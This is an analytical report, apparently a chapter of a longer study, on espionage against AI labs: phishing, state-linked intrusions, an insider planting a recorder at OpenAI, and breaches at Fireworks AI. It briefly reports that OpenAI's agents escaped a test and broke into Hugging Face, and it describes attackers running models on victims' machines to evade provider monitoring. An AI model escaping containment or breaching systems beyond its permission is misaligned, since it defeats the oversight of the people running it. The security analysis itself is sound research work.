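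For the theft of know-how, the Slack messages matter most, and little is known about them. Reuters says employees discussed "sensitive model details" in the channels. Anthropic's replies, as reported in the press, address customers' data, code and weights, but not what a competitor could have learned from the messages. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, called the access to Slack the scariest of the recent hacks, because both laboratories do most of their work there.

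A senior Trump administration official said that if "a bunch of kids" with a new company could do this, then "potentially the Chinese aren't far behind". That is a reasonable inference about ability, and Pedhapati made a similar point when he said he did not think his own team could match other attackers. But the tests are not evidence that China or anyone else has done the same, and Anthropic says it found no sign that others had used the flaws. The researchers also stopped early, whereas a spy would have to keep reading for weeks undetected. Anthropic's monitoring detected part of Cathedral's activity even during a short intrusion, though only after the agents had reached the transcripts and the messages.

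### Open research and compartments

The usual remedy is to divide the company's information into compartments and let people read only what their work requires, as spy agencies and weapons programmes have long done.

A rough calculation shows the appeal of compartments. Suppose an attacker has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of taking over any given employee's account. If 2,000 employees can read about a project, the chance that the attacker takes over at least one of their accounts is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86 per cent. If only 100 can, it is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10 per cent. The calculation assumes each account's risk is independent, but one flaw in a shared service can expose many accounts at once, as Hacktron's break-in showed. Compartments also do little against an employee who steals from their own compartment, as Ding mostly did.

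Strict internal compartments can hinder research. Many AI researchers come from universities, where people discuss unfinished work freely, and Reuters reports that OpenAI and Anthropic kept some of that openness to attract staff and encourage new ideas. An engineer who cannot see a colleague's failed experiment may repeat it, wasting computing power that a thief could save by stealing the results. Coding agents are also less useful if they can see only part of the code.

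A laboratory also cannot easily reduce the risk by choosing whom it hires. The Times noted in 2024 that federal and California law prevents OpenAI from excluding people because of their nationality, and policy researchers warned that keeping foreign talent out could significantly slow American AI. Matt Knight, then OpenAI's head of security, said the company needed "the best and brightest minds" and had to work out how to handle the accompanying risks. Limiting what each person can read is one of the few precautions left to a company that hires widely.

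Former employees doubt that the companies will accept the delay. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so intense. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, objected to a private company running such a project from its Slack. Frenkel and colleagues report that two current employees warned OpenAI's executives by email that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible. Their warning was mainly about what the models might do, but it fits what three people told Reuters, that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal testing tools.

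OpenAI disputes that it is careless about security. Its spokesperson Elana Widmann called it one of the most targeted organisations in the world and said it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. The company says it now reviews its internal tools regularly and has restricted access to sensitive work, and one of Reuters' five sources confirmed the restriction. The restriction matters most for protecting know-how, but it is hard to judge from outside because OpenAI has given few details of who can still read what.

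In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After that incident, in August, OpenAI assigned a quarter of its product engineers to find and fix weaknesses. It also began using AI models to search its systems for excessive permissions and unintended connections between them, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026). Hacktron had exploited one such connection. In September, OpenAI disclosed security incidents it had previously kept private and announced a new disclosure policy.

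On 2 November OpenAI announced a second round of this work and named Cathedral, which had recently broken into Anthropic, as a partner. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026) noted the next day that OpenAI had not said when the round would begin. The company also raised its bounties. A flaw that lets an attacker take over a user's account with a single click could now earn its finder $51,577, according to an example in Centrum.cz's *Hackeři získávají nebezpečnou výhodu. Podle OpenAI klasické zabezpečení nestačí* (2026). That is about eight times what OpenAI paid Hacktron for taking over OpenAI employees' accounts and reaching the company's code.

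## Phishing and network intrusion against AI researchers

A year after an intruder read OpenAI's internal messages, a suspected Chinese hacking group sent phishing emails to several OpenAI employees to try to get into their computers. The attempt apparently failed, and OpenAI disclosed it publicly, as it had not done with the earlier breach. Another group, which Google links to China, broke into medical research institutions in the United States and Canada and searched for AI research along with much other material. No public evidence shows that either group obtained an AI model or a training method.

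### The SweetSpecter emails

A phishing email tricks its reader into opening a harmful file or giving away a password. In spear phishing, the sender chooses the victims individually. In May 2024, the security company Proofpoint found a spear phishing campaign that appeared to target fewer than ten people, all connected to one leading American AI organisation (*Security Brief*, 2024). Proofpoint did not name the organisation, but OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) disclosed in October that OpenAI staff had received emails with the same attachment, "some problems.zip". Proofpoint called the group behind the campaign UNK_SweetSpecter, and OpenAI called it SweetSpecter.

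The sender wrote from a free email account, posed as a ChatGPT user in need of support and sought to reach "technical personnel". Anyone who opened the attachment would have seen a document full of error messages while a hidden program installed SugarGh0st, a remote-access tool that lets an attacker control the computer, record keystrokes, take screenshots and copy files. SugarGh0st is a customised version of the much older Gh0st RAT, and Proofpoint considered neither the tool nor the method sophisticated. The group put its effort into choosing its victims and a story to suit them, since people who work on ChatGPT have a professional reason to look at its error messages.

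OpenAI learned of the campaign from what it calls a credible source, presumably Proofpoint, which supplied the picture of the email in OpenAI's report. Its security team contacted the targeted employees and found that existing filters had stopped the messages before they reached company mailboxes. The group had also written to personal addresses, which a company's filters do not normally cover. OpenAI says those attempts also failed, but does not explain how it checked.

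Compromising a single employee's computer would have let the attacker see whatever that employee could see, which at OpenAI could include colleagues' messages and code from many projects. Proofpoint thought the group probably wanted non-public information about generative AI. The group was more likely to get know-how than weights, because it could have read messages and code on an engineer's computer, while copying weights would have meant getting from that computer into more restricted systems.

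SweetSpecter also used ChatGPT while it was trying to break into OpenAI. OpenAI found accounts that used the same infrastructure as the emails. Their users had asked about known software flaws, and had also asked for variations on a job recruitment message and for file names that would keep attachments from being blocked. OpenAI banned the accounts and judged that the group could have found the same help in public sources.

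### How investigators got from the tool to China

Attribution usually means working out which intrusions the same people carried out, then where those people are, and finally whom they work for. The evidence about SweetSpecter gets weaker at each step.

There is good technical evidence that the same people were behind this campaign and earlier ones. The files closely resembled those in previous SugarGh0st attacks, down to the same false timestamps. The internet domain that controlled the tool had also briefly shared a server address with a domain from those attacks. Unrelated customers of a hosting company can share an address, so this overlap alone would be weak evidence, but it is unlikely to be a coincidence when the files are also nearly identical. OpenAI (2025) described a more direct link in a later phishing case, where someone had reportedly registered a ChatGPT account with an email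 address that also sent phishing messages. OpenAI connected that activity with China because the operators used Chinese and targeted Taiwan's semiconductor industry, among others.

Investigators relied mainly on language to place SweetSpecter's operators in China. Cisco Talos, the research group that first described SugarGh0st, assessed with medium confidence that the operators were likely Chinese-speaking. It based this on traces of language in the files, the use of Gh0st RAT, a tool popular with Chinese-speaking hackers, and the choice of targets. Proofpoint saw the same traces in earlier campaigns but had no further intelligence to strengthen the attribution. The traces may only reflect the settings of the computer used to build the files, and a careful attacker can fake them. Many Chinese speakers live outside China, and anyone can use Gh0st RAT because its source code has been public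 for years.

The group's other targets are the best evidence that it spies for a government. Cisco Talos collected decoy documents that appeared to be meant for ministries in Angola, Kazakhstan, India and Latvia, among others. Most were scans of official papers that do not seem to be available online, so the group may have stolen them in earlier intrusions. Intelligence services routinely collect foreign ministry circulars, which are of little use to criminals. This evidence does not show whether officials ordered the intrusions, paid a contractor or bought the results afterwards.

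Proofpoint said it could not attribute the campaigns "with high confidence to a specific state objective", and it uses the prefix UNK_ for groups it has not yet observed enough to give a permanent number. OpenAI wrote of a "suspected China-based adversary", which gives a suspected location but not an employer. It based this on the assessment of a credible source. If that source was Proofpoint, the two companies' reports do not confirm each other. China's government has repeatedly denied American accusations of hacking and called them smear campaigns, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says China-Linked Group Tried to Phish Its Employees* (2024).

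Proofpoint also linked the timing to a Reuters report of 8 May 2024 that the US government was working on limits to Chinese access to generative AI. Proofpoint's list of files dates the malicious attachment to the same day. The company suggested that if Chinese organisations could not get the technology, hackers aligned with China might target people who had it.

This is a plausible motive, but the Reuters report can hardly have prompted the campaign. Cisco Talos dated the control domain's creation to March and recorded traffic to it in April. The group may have learned of the American plans from another source, or it may have wanted OpenAI's secrets regardless.

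An email campaign unrelated to reports of new American restrictions on Chinese AI would also often coincide with one by chance. If such reports appear at random, once a fortnight on average, the chance that any given day falls within three days of one is 1 − e^(−7/14), or about 39 per cent. The list of recipients is far better evidence of what the group was after.

### UNC6508 in hospitals and universities

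Google calls the other group UNC6508. *Public and Private Medical Community Targeted by China-Nexus Threat Actor* (Whitsell, McGuiness and Umair, 2026) describes the group's campaign against universities, hospitals, military health institutions, professional bodies and health regulators in North America. Google's researchers found the group's malware at several organisations in the United States and Canada.

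The fullest account is of an intrusion at an unnamed medical research institution. In September 2023 the group got into a server running REDCap, a program medical researchers use for databases and surveys. Three months later it installed software that collected people's passwords as they logged in, which went unnoticed for more than a year. Some of the passwords also gave access to other parts of the network, including an administrator's account. From there the group set the institution's email system to secretly forward copies of selected messages. Google observed activity until November 2025, 26 months after the break-in.

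Universities and teaching hospitals are easier to break into than a company such as OpenAI. Their departments often run their own servers, visiting researchers come and go, and old software stays in use because long studies depend on it. UNC6508 searched several institutions for outdated versions of REDCap, although Google could not confirm how it first got in.

A thief would also find different material at a university. Academics publish most of their AI research, so a stolen draft may bring only a few months' advantage. Many university groups have few chips and work on methods that save computing power. A developer under export controls needs such methods, but the groups usually publish them too. Unpublished research for the armed forces is a more likely target, as are medical data that a hospital cannot legally release.

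Whitsell and colleagues count AI among the group's interests, along with uncrewed vehicles, offensive cyber programmes and the operations of the US military's Indo-Pacific Command. The group's forwarding rule picked out emails using a list of words, names and addresses that covered geopolitical and military strategy, advanced technology and medical research. One entry was chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that caused an outbreak in China's Guangdong province from July 2025. The list is unusually good evidence of intent because the attackers wrote it for their own use. Spelling mistakes suggest that somebody maintained it by hand.

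The list is much weaker evidence of what the group obtained. Google has not reported that any forwarded message contained AI research, let alone a model. AI also seems to have been less central to the campaign than press summaries suggest. Whitsell told Cybersecurity Dive that the group had "a broad scope of objectives", and gave medical research, American defence strategy, autonomous defence and uncrewed vehicles as examples. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (2026) instead describes a campaign that specifically targets proprietary AI research.

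Google attributes the activity to UNC6508 "with high confidence", but this means only that it is confident the same group carried out these intrusions, based on shared infrastructure, the same malware and similar targets. Google links the group to the Chinese state because its priorities match those of earlier espionage that Google attributes to the state. CyberScoop reports that UNC6508 does not overlap with any other publicly known group. Google has some unconfirmed evidence that the group is large and divided into teams. The account names no official or agency. Even so, the case for a state link seems stronger than for SweetSpecter, because few private thieves would stay in a medical institution's network for more than a year and then use it to collect emails about military strategy and a tropical disease.

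### AI models on the victims' computers

On 8 September 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported on hackers' use of AI in the second quarter of the year. It found that intruders had installed an open-weight model in the cloud environments (rented data-centre computers) of organisations they had broken into. Google suspects UNC6508 but has not firmly attributed the activity to it, according to *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026).

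Running a model on a victim's machine saves the hackers money, but secrecy may matter more to them. A company that sells access to its models can monitor what customers ask and close their accounts, as OpenAI did with SweetSpecter's. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) explains that nobody at an AI company sees the questions when the model runs on a victim's machine. Only the victim can detect the activity, and a research institution may not notice it because its computing bills are already high and irregular.

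The amounts of computing time stolen are far too small for training, so theft is not a practical way round the chip controls for that purpose, even though the chips are already outside China and the thief needs no licence. The training run of 6 × 10²⁴ operations described earlier takes about 4.2 million hours on a single H100 chip, or about 60 years on a server with eight of them.

Criminals who hijack cloud accounts to use AI have cost victims hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026). If a victim were billed $300,000, all of it for H100s at $3 an hour, the thief would have had 100,000 chip-hours, or 2.4 per cent of the training run.

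Robbing 42 victims would not solve the problem, because chips in 42 separate clouds would spend most of their time waiting for one another's results. An attacker who took 2,000 linked chips from a single victim would need them for almost three months, and the victim would probably notice long before then.

A single stolen server can run a finished model for a small team of hackers who want help writing code or sorting stolen emails. Such servers do almost nothing for a Chinese developer short of chips, but they may help spies break into that developer's competitors.

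### The 58 per cent

CrowdStrike's *2026 Technology Threat Landscape Report* (2026) attributed more than 58 per cent of state-sponsored "targeted intrusions" against technology companies between April 2025 and March 2026 to groups linked to China. This widely reported figure seems to suggest theft on a much larger scale. The security company announced the result in June under a headline about China stealing the AI capabilities it cannot build.

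Its other percentages have different bases, which makes them easy to confuse:

| Share | Of what | Attributed to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More than 58% | State-sponsored targeted intrusions against technology companies | Groups linked to China |
| 47% | State-sponsored interactive intrusions against technology companies, in which a person works inside the system by hand | Famous Chollima, a North Korean group |
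| 65% | All interactive intrusions against technology companies | Criminals |

The first two shares add up to more than 100 per cent, so they cannot be parts of the same total. Famous Chollima mainly places North Koreans in remote jobs under false identities to earn money for their government.

TechInformed's *CrowdStrike* (2026) notes that the 58 per cent covers companies in computer hardware, semiconductors, software and IT services. AI developers are a small part of that group, and intruders often enter a technology company for reasons unrelated to its inventions, so the figure does not measure attempts to steal AI technology. One of the Chinese groups targeted email systems in East and Southeast Asia that might give access to government messages. Another tried common passwords on accounts at more than 340 mostly American organisations in many industries. CrowdStrike adds that such groups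 use technology suppliers to reach the suppliers' customers.

CrowdStrike's analysts are more cautious than its headline. They infer from China's wish to be technologically self-sufficient that AI capabilities are "likely a high-value target" for the country. Neither their summary nor CrowdStrike's announcement names a stolen AI model. They also give a percentage without the number of intrusions behind it, and a share can rise because other countries' hackers have become less active.

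The attributions are also somewhat circular, because CrowdStrike says it based them on "observed targeting patterns". If analysts attribute an intrusion to China partly because the victim has something China wants, the resulting figures will tend to show China targeting such victims. CrowdStrike probably had other evidence, but it also sells protection against the attacks it counts.

Google's reports fit a more modest reading. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group (2026) reported seeing no direct attacks on frontier models by advanced persistent threats, the well-resourced and often state-backed groups that stay in a network for a long time. According to ITmedia's *サイバー攻撃者はAIを使うだけではない 企業のAI資産自体を狙い始めている* (2026), Google's September report describes thefts of proprietary models, as well as distillation attempts that used over 100 million prompts in one case. But the thieves who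 took the models were extortionists. For instance, one group stole drug research and a healthcare organisation's own model, then threatened to publish both unless it was paid.

Thefts by criminals are much more likely to become public than thefts by spies, because extortionists have to tell the victim what they took, while spies hope nobody finds out. No theft of a frontier model by Chinese hackers is known, which is some evidence that such thefts are rare, but UNC6508's long stay in one network shows that investigators could easily have missed one.

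### Chinese accusations against the United States

China makes similar accusations against the United States, and its investigators use similar reasoning. In September 2022 the National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center and the Chinese security company 360 accused the US National Security Agency (NSA) of breaking into Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does aerospace and military research. They reported finding 41 hacking tools, 16 of which were identical to NSA tools that a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked years earlier. They also said that 98 per cent of the activity occurred between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m. in Beijing, which is office hours in Washington in summer, and that it stopped at weekends and on American holidays.

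This evidence is more detailed than Proofpoint's on SweetSpecter, but anyone could use the tools after the leak, and a hacker could keep American working hours to look American. The Chinese investigators said in response to the first objection that the attackers had planted some of the tools before the leak, but outsiders cannot check this without the university's records. 360 also has an interest in the dispute, since the United States put it on the Entity List in 2020.

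In December 2024 China's national computer emergency team, CNCERT, said that trade secrets had been taken from an institute that designs advanced materials, and that it suspected an American intelligence agency. In October 2025 the Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of a campaign that began in 2022 against the National Time Service Center, the Chinese Academy of Sciences institute that keeps the country's official time.

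Beijing's general charge that the United States hacks Chinese research institutions is credible and has support from outside the Chinese government. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, told the South China Morning Post in 2013 that the agency had broken into the network of Tsinghua University in Beijing. None of the individual cases against the United States concerns an AI model, and all remain allegations, as do the SweetSpecter and UNC6508 cases.

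The materials case comes closest to the theft that American officials accuse China of. The US government maintains that its agencies spy for national security and do not steal trade secrets to help American companies. It also has less need to steal methods that make up for a shortage of chips, because American companies can buy the chips. American intelligence agencies would still have good reason to spy on Chinese AI laboratories, if only to learn how much progress they have made with their existing hardware.

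## The recording device found at OpenAI in 2026

Suspicion of spying on American AI laboratories extends beyond China. In October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, whom prosecutors accuse of hiding an audio recorder in a room where the company's executives meet. They have charged him only with intercepting conversations. They have described his contacts with a member of the Saudi royal family and a Saudi minister, but have not made public any evidence that anyone in Saudi Arabia requested or received a recording. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty and, as of December, is awaiting trial.

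### The search for whoever planted it

Alfozan, 35, studied at MIT and Berkeley, worked at Meta for five years and became a permanent US resident in 2020, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man*. He joined OpenAI in July 2025. RAED Ventures, an investment firm in Riyadh, lists him as a venture partner.

According to the criminal complaint, Alfozan's interest in OpenAI's meeting rooms dates to August 2026. The Israeli news site Kikar HaShabbat reports that between 17 August and 16 September he used an AI tool for staff to ask where outside partners usually met OpenAI employees and which meetings were due in a particular room that day. In September someone used a chatbot account linked to his wife to ask how to build, install and remotely access an audio recorder. Security cameras filmed Alfozan near the executive conference room eight times that month, although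 he had no permission to attend meetings there. The room had no camera, so no footage shows anyone planting the device.

OpenAI staff found the recorder on 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper behind a television, and concluded that it had been there since about 28 September, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The contents were encrypted, and the company recovered no files from the memory card. It then put a camera in the room, which filmed Alfozan on 5 October entering and apparently checking behind the television. Later that day, The Tribune reports, security staff searched a bag he had left in another room and found his identification and a second, similar recorder. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, three days before he was due to fly to Saudi Arabia on a one-way ticket. OpenAI dismissed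 him on the day of his arrest.

OpenAI says it used its own AI models to work out where the device came from and which employee had planted it. It has not explained what the models did, and it has an interest in crediting them because it sells them. The models may well have shortened the search, but the camera and the bag would probably have led to Alfozan without them.

OpenAI also called the device "sophisticated", while the complaint describes a small circuit board that anyone can buy. The Los Angeles Times found it on Amazon for $24. The low price does not rule out state involvement, since spies use cheap equipment too, but nothing about the hardware suggests it.

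OpenAI found the recorder quickly, but someone had apparently been recording for weeks. Prosecutors later reported hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer, including dozens of meetings or conversations at OpenAI "throughout September 2026", according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*. Someone had sorted the files by date, renamed them by content and used AI to transcribe some of them. At least some seem to have been uploaded to Dropbox, an online storage service. A device installed on 28 September cannot have made most of these recordings, so either it had also been installed earlier or there was another device.

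Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which relays a Financial Times report, puts the recordings at more than 160 hours and says the engineer taped dozens of meetings within three weeks. Over 15 working days, 160 hours would average almost eleven hours a day, so either the recorder often ran in an empty room or many of the files have nothing to do with OpenAI.

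### One charge, and three that prosecutors have not brought

Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* reports that a grand jury indicted Alfozan on 27 October on one count of intercepting oral communications. If convicted, he could face up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $250,000 and then three years under supervision. The more serious crimes that people associate with the case all require proof of what he meant to do with the recordings or whom he was working for.

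| Crime | What prosecutors would have to prove | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interception of oral communications | He deliberately recorded, or tried to record, other people's private conversations | Charged, one count |
| Theft of trade secrets | He took secrets to benefit someone other than OpenAI, knowing or intending that this would injure the company | Not charged |
| Economic espionage | He took secrets, knowing or intending that a foreign government would benefit | Not charged |
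| Acting as an undeclared agent of a foreign government | He agreed to act under that government's direction or control | Not charged |

Federal law generally lets people record conversations they take part in. This is probably why prosecutors stress that Alfozan recorded many meetings he did not attend and had no right to attend.

Prosecutors changed their account of the evidence within a week in November. At first they told the court that they knew of nothing to show that Alfozan had spied, worked for another country's government or taken trade secrets, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. On 23 November they wrote that many of the recordings contained discussions of "what may be trade secrets". A day later prosecutor Nick Parker told the court that investigators had recovered 540 recordings from one device and had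 certainly found trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer. Both positions can be true, because having a trade secret on a computer is theft only if the person had the intent the law requires. Prosecutors may also have listened to more of the files between the statements.

Two judges have been sceptical about holding Alfozan on the one charge. Vince Chhabria, the judge in the Ding case, questioned in November whether Alfozan should stay in custody unless the government disclosed evidence for something more serious. Magistrate Judge Alex Tse refused bail in October but granted it on 24 November. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," he said, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. Alfozan must pay $500,000 of a $1 million bond, and three friends guarantee the rest. He wears an ankle monitor, has a curfew and may not leave the Northern District of California.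 The court has set the trial for 20 January 2027, but the defence plans to ask for more time.

Alfozan denies stealing trade secrets for Saudi Arabia. His lawyer, David Rizk, wrote that Alfozan "has no special or covert ties to the Saudi government" and had given investigators access to his phone. Rizk expects most or all of the government's concerns to prove "illusory". Alfozan's previous lawyer, William Pernik, called the allegations completely out of character. The defence has also described him as an overly curious tinkerer who meant no harm. Prosecutors found other electronic devices at his home, which his lawyers say monitor heating, water use and the cat's litter box.

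That may explain the gadgets. But if the prosecutors' description of the files is accurate, tinkering doesn't explain well why dozens of meetings were recorded, sorted and labelled by subject, and somebody wanted to use what was in them. Alfozan could have wanted the information for himself, since he held OpenAI shares and was thinking about his next job. By late October, prosecutors had not said what he might have intended.

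### The Saudi contacts

Prosecutors say Alfozan was in frequent contact with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family, who repeatedly tried to recruit him to a new AI venture in Saudi Arabia. Alfozan replied that he would not leave OpenAI until his stock had vested, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News, *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (2026).

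These messages are weak evidence of espionage. Someone running a spy inside OpenAI would normally want him to stay, but this person was urging him to leave. A recruit might still bring secrets to impress a new employer, as Ding apparently hoped to do in China, and so might have reason to record the meetings without being told to.

Prosecutors say Alfozan repeatedly asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, about the company's dealings with the Saudi communications ministry and with Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund. He looked up a visit by ministry officials to OpenAI's offices on 9 September and afterwards searched for internal discussion of it, including Slack messages. The Indian Express reports that he also tried to find out which OpenAI officials were most likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers. During the same weeks he was in touch with the ministry,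 including the minister, Abdullah Alswaha. UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody* reports that investigators say he opened a folder called "Saudi Gov Docs". At least one recording is of a meeting between OpenAI and a foreign government, which press accounts do not name.

A ministry negotiating with OpenAI would want to know what the company says about it in private. But Alfozan, reportedly OpenAI's only Saudi employee, also went regularly to events that brought Silicon Valley and the kingdom together, and in September he hosted a round table that Alswaha attended. He might have looked up a ministerial visit because he hoped to take part in it.

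The Saudi government helped Alfozan after his arrest, but that help does not show what anyone in the government had asked him to do before September. Its consulate offered to pay his entire bond and promised not to issue him travel documents. The offer mattered to the court because Alfozan would have lost nothing of his own by fleeing. The consulate also booked an earlier flight home for his wife and baby. *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail* (Metz and Mekelburg) reports that the family cancelled those tickets after her brother-in-law, a Saudi naval officer, had booked them another flight. The defence says that she had to leave because her work authorisation had ended, and that the couple had planned to spend his parental leave in Saudi Arabia.

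Prosecutors have not disclosed any message asking for a recording, any file sent to an official or any payment for the recordings. Alfozan was applying to a leadership programme at the Misk Foundation in Riyadh, but the application does not establish any of these.

In 2022 a jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, who had managed Twitter's media partnerships in the Middle East, of acting as an agent of a foreign government. The US Department of Justice's *Former Twitter Employee Found Guilty of Acting as an Agent* describes a bribery scheme to obtain information about Twitter users and pass it on for Saudi Arabia and its royal family. The proof in that earlier case was firmer because the jury heard about both payment and who received the information. Even so, it acquitted him on five of the fraud counts, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*. The Saudi state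 has used an insider at an American technology company before, which makes the suspicion about Alfozan reasonable but is not evidence against him.

A grand jury indicted three Silicon Valley engineers, Samaneh Ghandali, Mohammadjavad Khosravi and Soroor Ghandali, for conspiring to steal trade secrets about hardware and other technology from Google and other companies. The US Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* says that confidential data went to several unauthorised places, including Iran. The charges are theft and obstruction of justice, and sending data to Iran would not in itself show that the Iranian government received it.

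### What a microphone can and cannot take

According to the complaint, people in the room often discussed unpublished research, product plans, possible deals, technical progress and dealings with governments. Executives also briefed officials there. A competitor who heard such meetings might learn that OpenAI was moving its chips from one line of research to another, or that its next model was behind schedule. The competitor could then avoid copying a project OpenAI was about to abandon.

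Executives may say that a new training technique worked, but they seldom list the settings an engineer needs to reproduce it, which are in the code and in the messages of the people who ran the experiments. A foreign government might learn more from the briefings, such as what American officials have heard about a model's ability to find flaws in software. Executives are also more likely to discuss the details of deals. Prosecutors say they found a photograph on Alfozan's phone of a confidential term sheet for a "strategic partnership" between OpenAI and another company. Knowing OpenAI's terms would not help anyone train a model, but it could save a business partner a lot of money in a negotiation.

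A microphone cannot capture model weights. People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, so 160 hours of uninterrupted talk would contain about 1.4 million words, or less than ten megabytes of text. The one-terabyte model described earlier is more than 100,000 times larger. Recorded conversations could still be valuable despite containing so little data, but they would not give the listener a model to run.

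OpenAI said in October that it had seen no sign of the employee "inappropriately accessing or exfiltrating" its weights, its source code or its customers' data. The statement is reassuring about the weights, but it comes from the company alone and predates the prosecutors' account of what was on his computer. It doesn't cover research plans and documents. Nor does it rule out authorized access to source code, a good deal of which an engineer can normally read as part of the job.

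### Vetting and nationality

Checks before hiring would probably not have kept Alfozan out. He had a good degree, known employers and legal residence, and The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026) notes that he had lived in California since 2015. His post at RAED Ventures was public. He had said in a podcast that he hoped to return to Saudi Arabia one day, and that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman had advised him to build up expertise in the United States first. These details would probably not have stood out before his arrest, because plenty of engineers who work abroad mean to go home eventually, and many advise companies there.

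Pernik asked people not to make assumptions based on his client's Saudi nationality. Such assumptions are unfair, and there is also a practical reason to avoid them. Suppose a laboratory has 5,000 employees, including 1,500 foreign nationals, and five employees will steal secrets. Even if a foreign national were three times as likely to steal as anyone else, about three of the thieves would be foreign and two would not. An employer that watched only its foreign staff would put about 1,497 innocent people under suspicion and miss two of the five thieves.

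Those 1,497 people could work elsewhere, and a laboratory that drives them away loses their knowledge, just as it would if a competitor had hired them. Colleagues who expect suspicion may also stop mentioning relatives' official jobs or approaches from foreign governments, which a security team most needs to hear about.

Watching what people do and limiting what they can reach would be more useful. A company can require all staff to declare outside posts and investments. It can ask why an engineer on the product team keeps looking up executives' meetings, and lock the room where they meet. Only executives and their assistants could book OpenAI's conference room, but somebody without a booking still got in. Regular checks of such rooms also help, and Antena 3 reports that a routine check found this recorder. The drawback of closer monitoring is that it covers every employee, while unusual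 searches usually have an ordinary explanation.

Nationality can also change. Alfozan had an interview for American citizenship scheduled for November 2026, so a rule aimed at foreigners would soon have stopped applying to him. Such a rule would never have applied to Abouammo, who was already an American citizen when he took Saudi bribes.

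## Theft of model weights: the Fireworks AI breach and the defences of frontier laboratories

No frontier laboratory has publicly reported the theft of a finished model's weights. The closest case in 2026 came in October, when intruders twice broke into Fireworks AI, a supplier that runs AI models for other businesses, and reached partly built models belonging to some of its customers. Evidence from the earlier break-in suggests that criminals who resell access to AI models were responsible, and nobody has publicly linked either break-in to a state.

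### The record up to December 2026

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. That is no longer quite true of AI models in general. Google's report of September 2026 described extortionists who took a healthcare organisation's own model, and two months later Fireworks disclosed that its customers' incomplete models had been accessed. The finding still appears to hold for frontier models. Anthropic says that Cathedral did not reach its weights, and OpenAI says it saw no sign that Alfozan took any, though outsiders have only the companies' word for this.

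The lack of known cases is weak evidence that none have occurred. A thief copies the weights and leaves the originals in place, so a laboratory may not notice the theft. A laboratory that did notice might keep quiet about it, as OpenAI did about its 2023 break-in.

People who received model weights legitimately have leaked them more than once. In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of models with 7 to 65 billion weights, to researchers who applied and accepted its conditions. About a week later somebody posted a download link on 4chan, making the files available to anyone. In January 2024 a compressed copy of a model by the French company Mistral appeared online. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. Neither leak required a break-in, because the developers had already given copies to people they could not supervise.

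### Two breaches at Fireworks AI

Fireworks sells access to open-weight models and tools for adapting them. It has more than 10,000 customers, and investors valued it at $17.5 billion in July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), which reprints a Bloomberg report.

On 6 October, Fireworks AI found that an outsider was using its internal credentials. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) recounts that the credentials gave access to a store of settings for evaluation jobs, which customers run to test how well a model performs. The settings included keys and tokens for other services. Fireworks said at the time that it had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets or training data. It has still not explained how the outsider got the credentials.

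A month later, on 9 November, the company revised its account. It said its investigators, from Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, had found that account and billing information had also been accessed. TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers* quotes the company as saying that, for a limited set of customers, the access extended to "secrets, datasets, and incomplete models".

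By then there had been another break-in. On 23 October an intruder attacked a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research machines, and the next day used that company's systems to reach the machines and run a program on them, which exposed more customer data. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the breach involved tens of thousands of files. Fireworks detected this intrusion the same day and says it has seen no successful intrusion into its customer-facing systems since 25 October, according to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026).

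Accounts differ on when the models were exposed. Claims Journal links their exposure to the breach of early October, while 杨 includes them in a single list covering both incidents. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that the later intruders reached datasets and "other AI-related data", which may or may not include weights. Fireworks has not said clearly that anyone copied the models. It wrote of an "impact" on them, which could mean that the intruders only read the files or that they took them.

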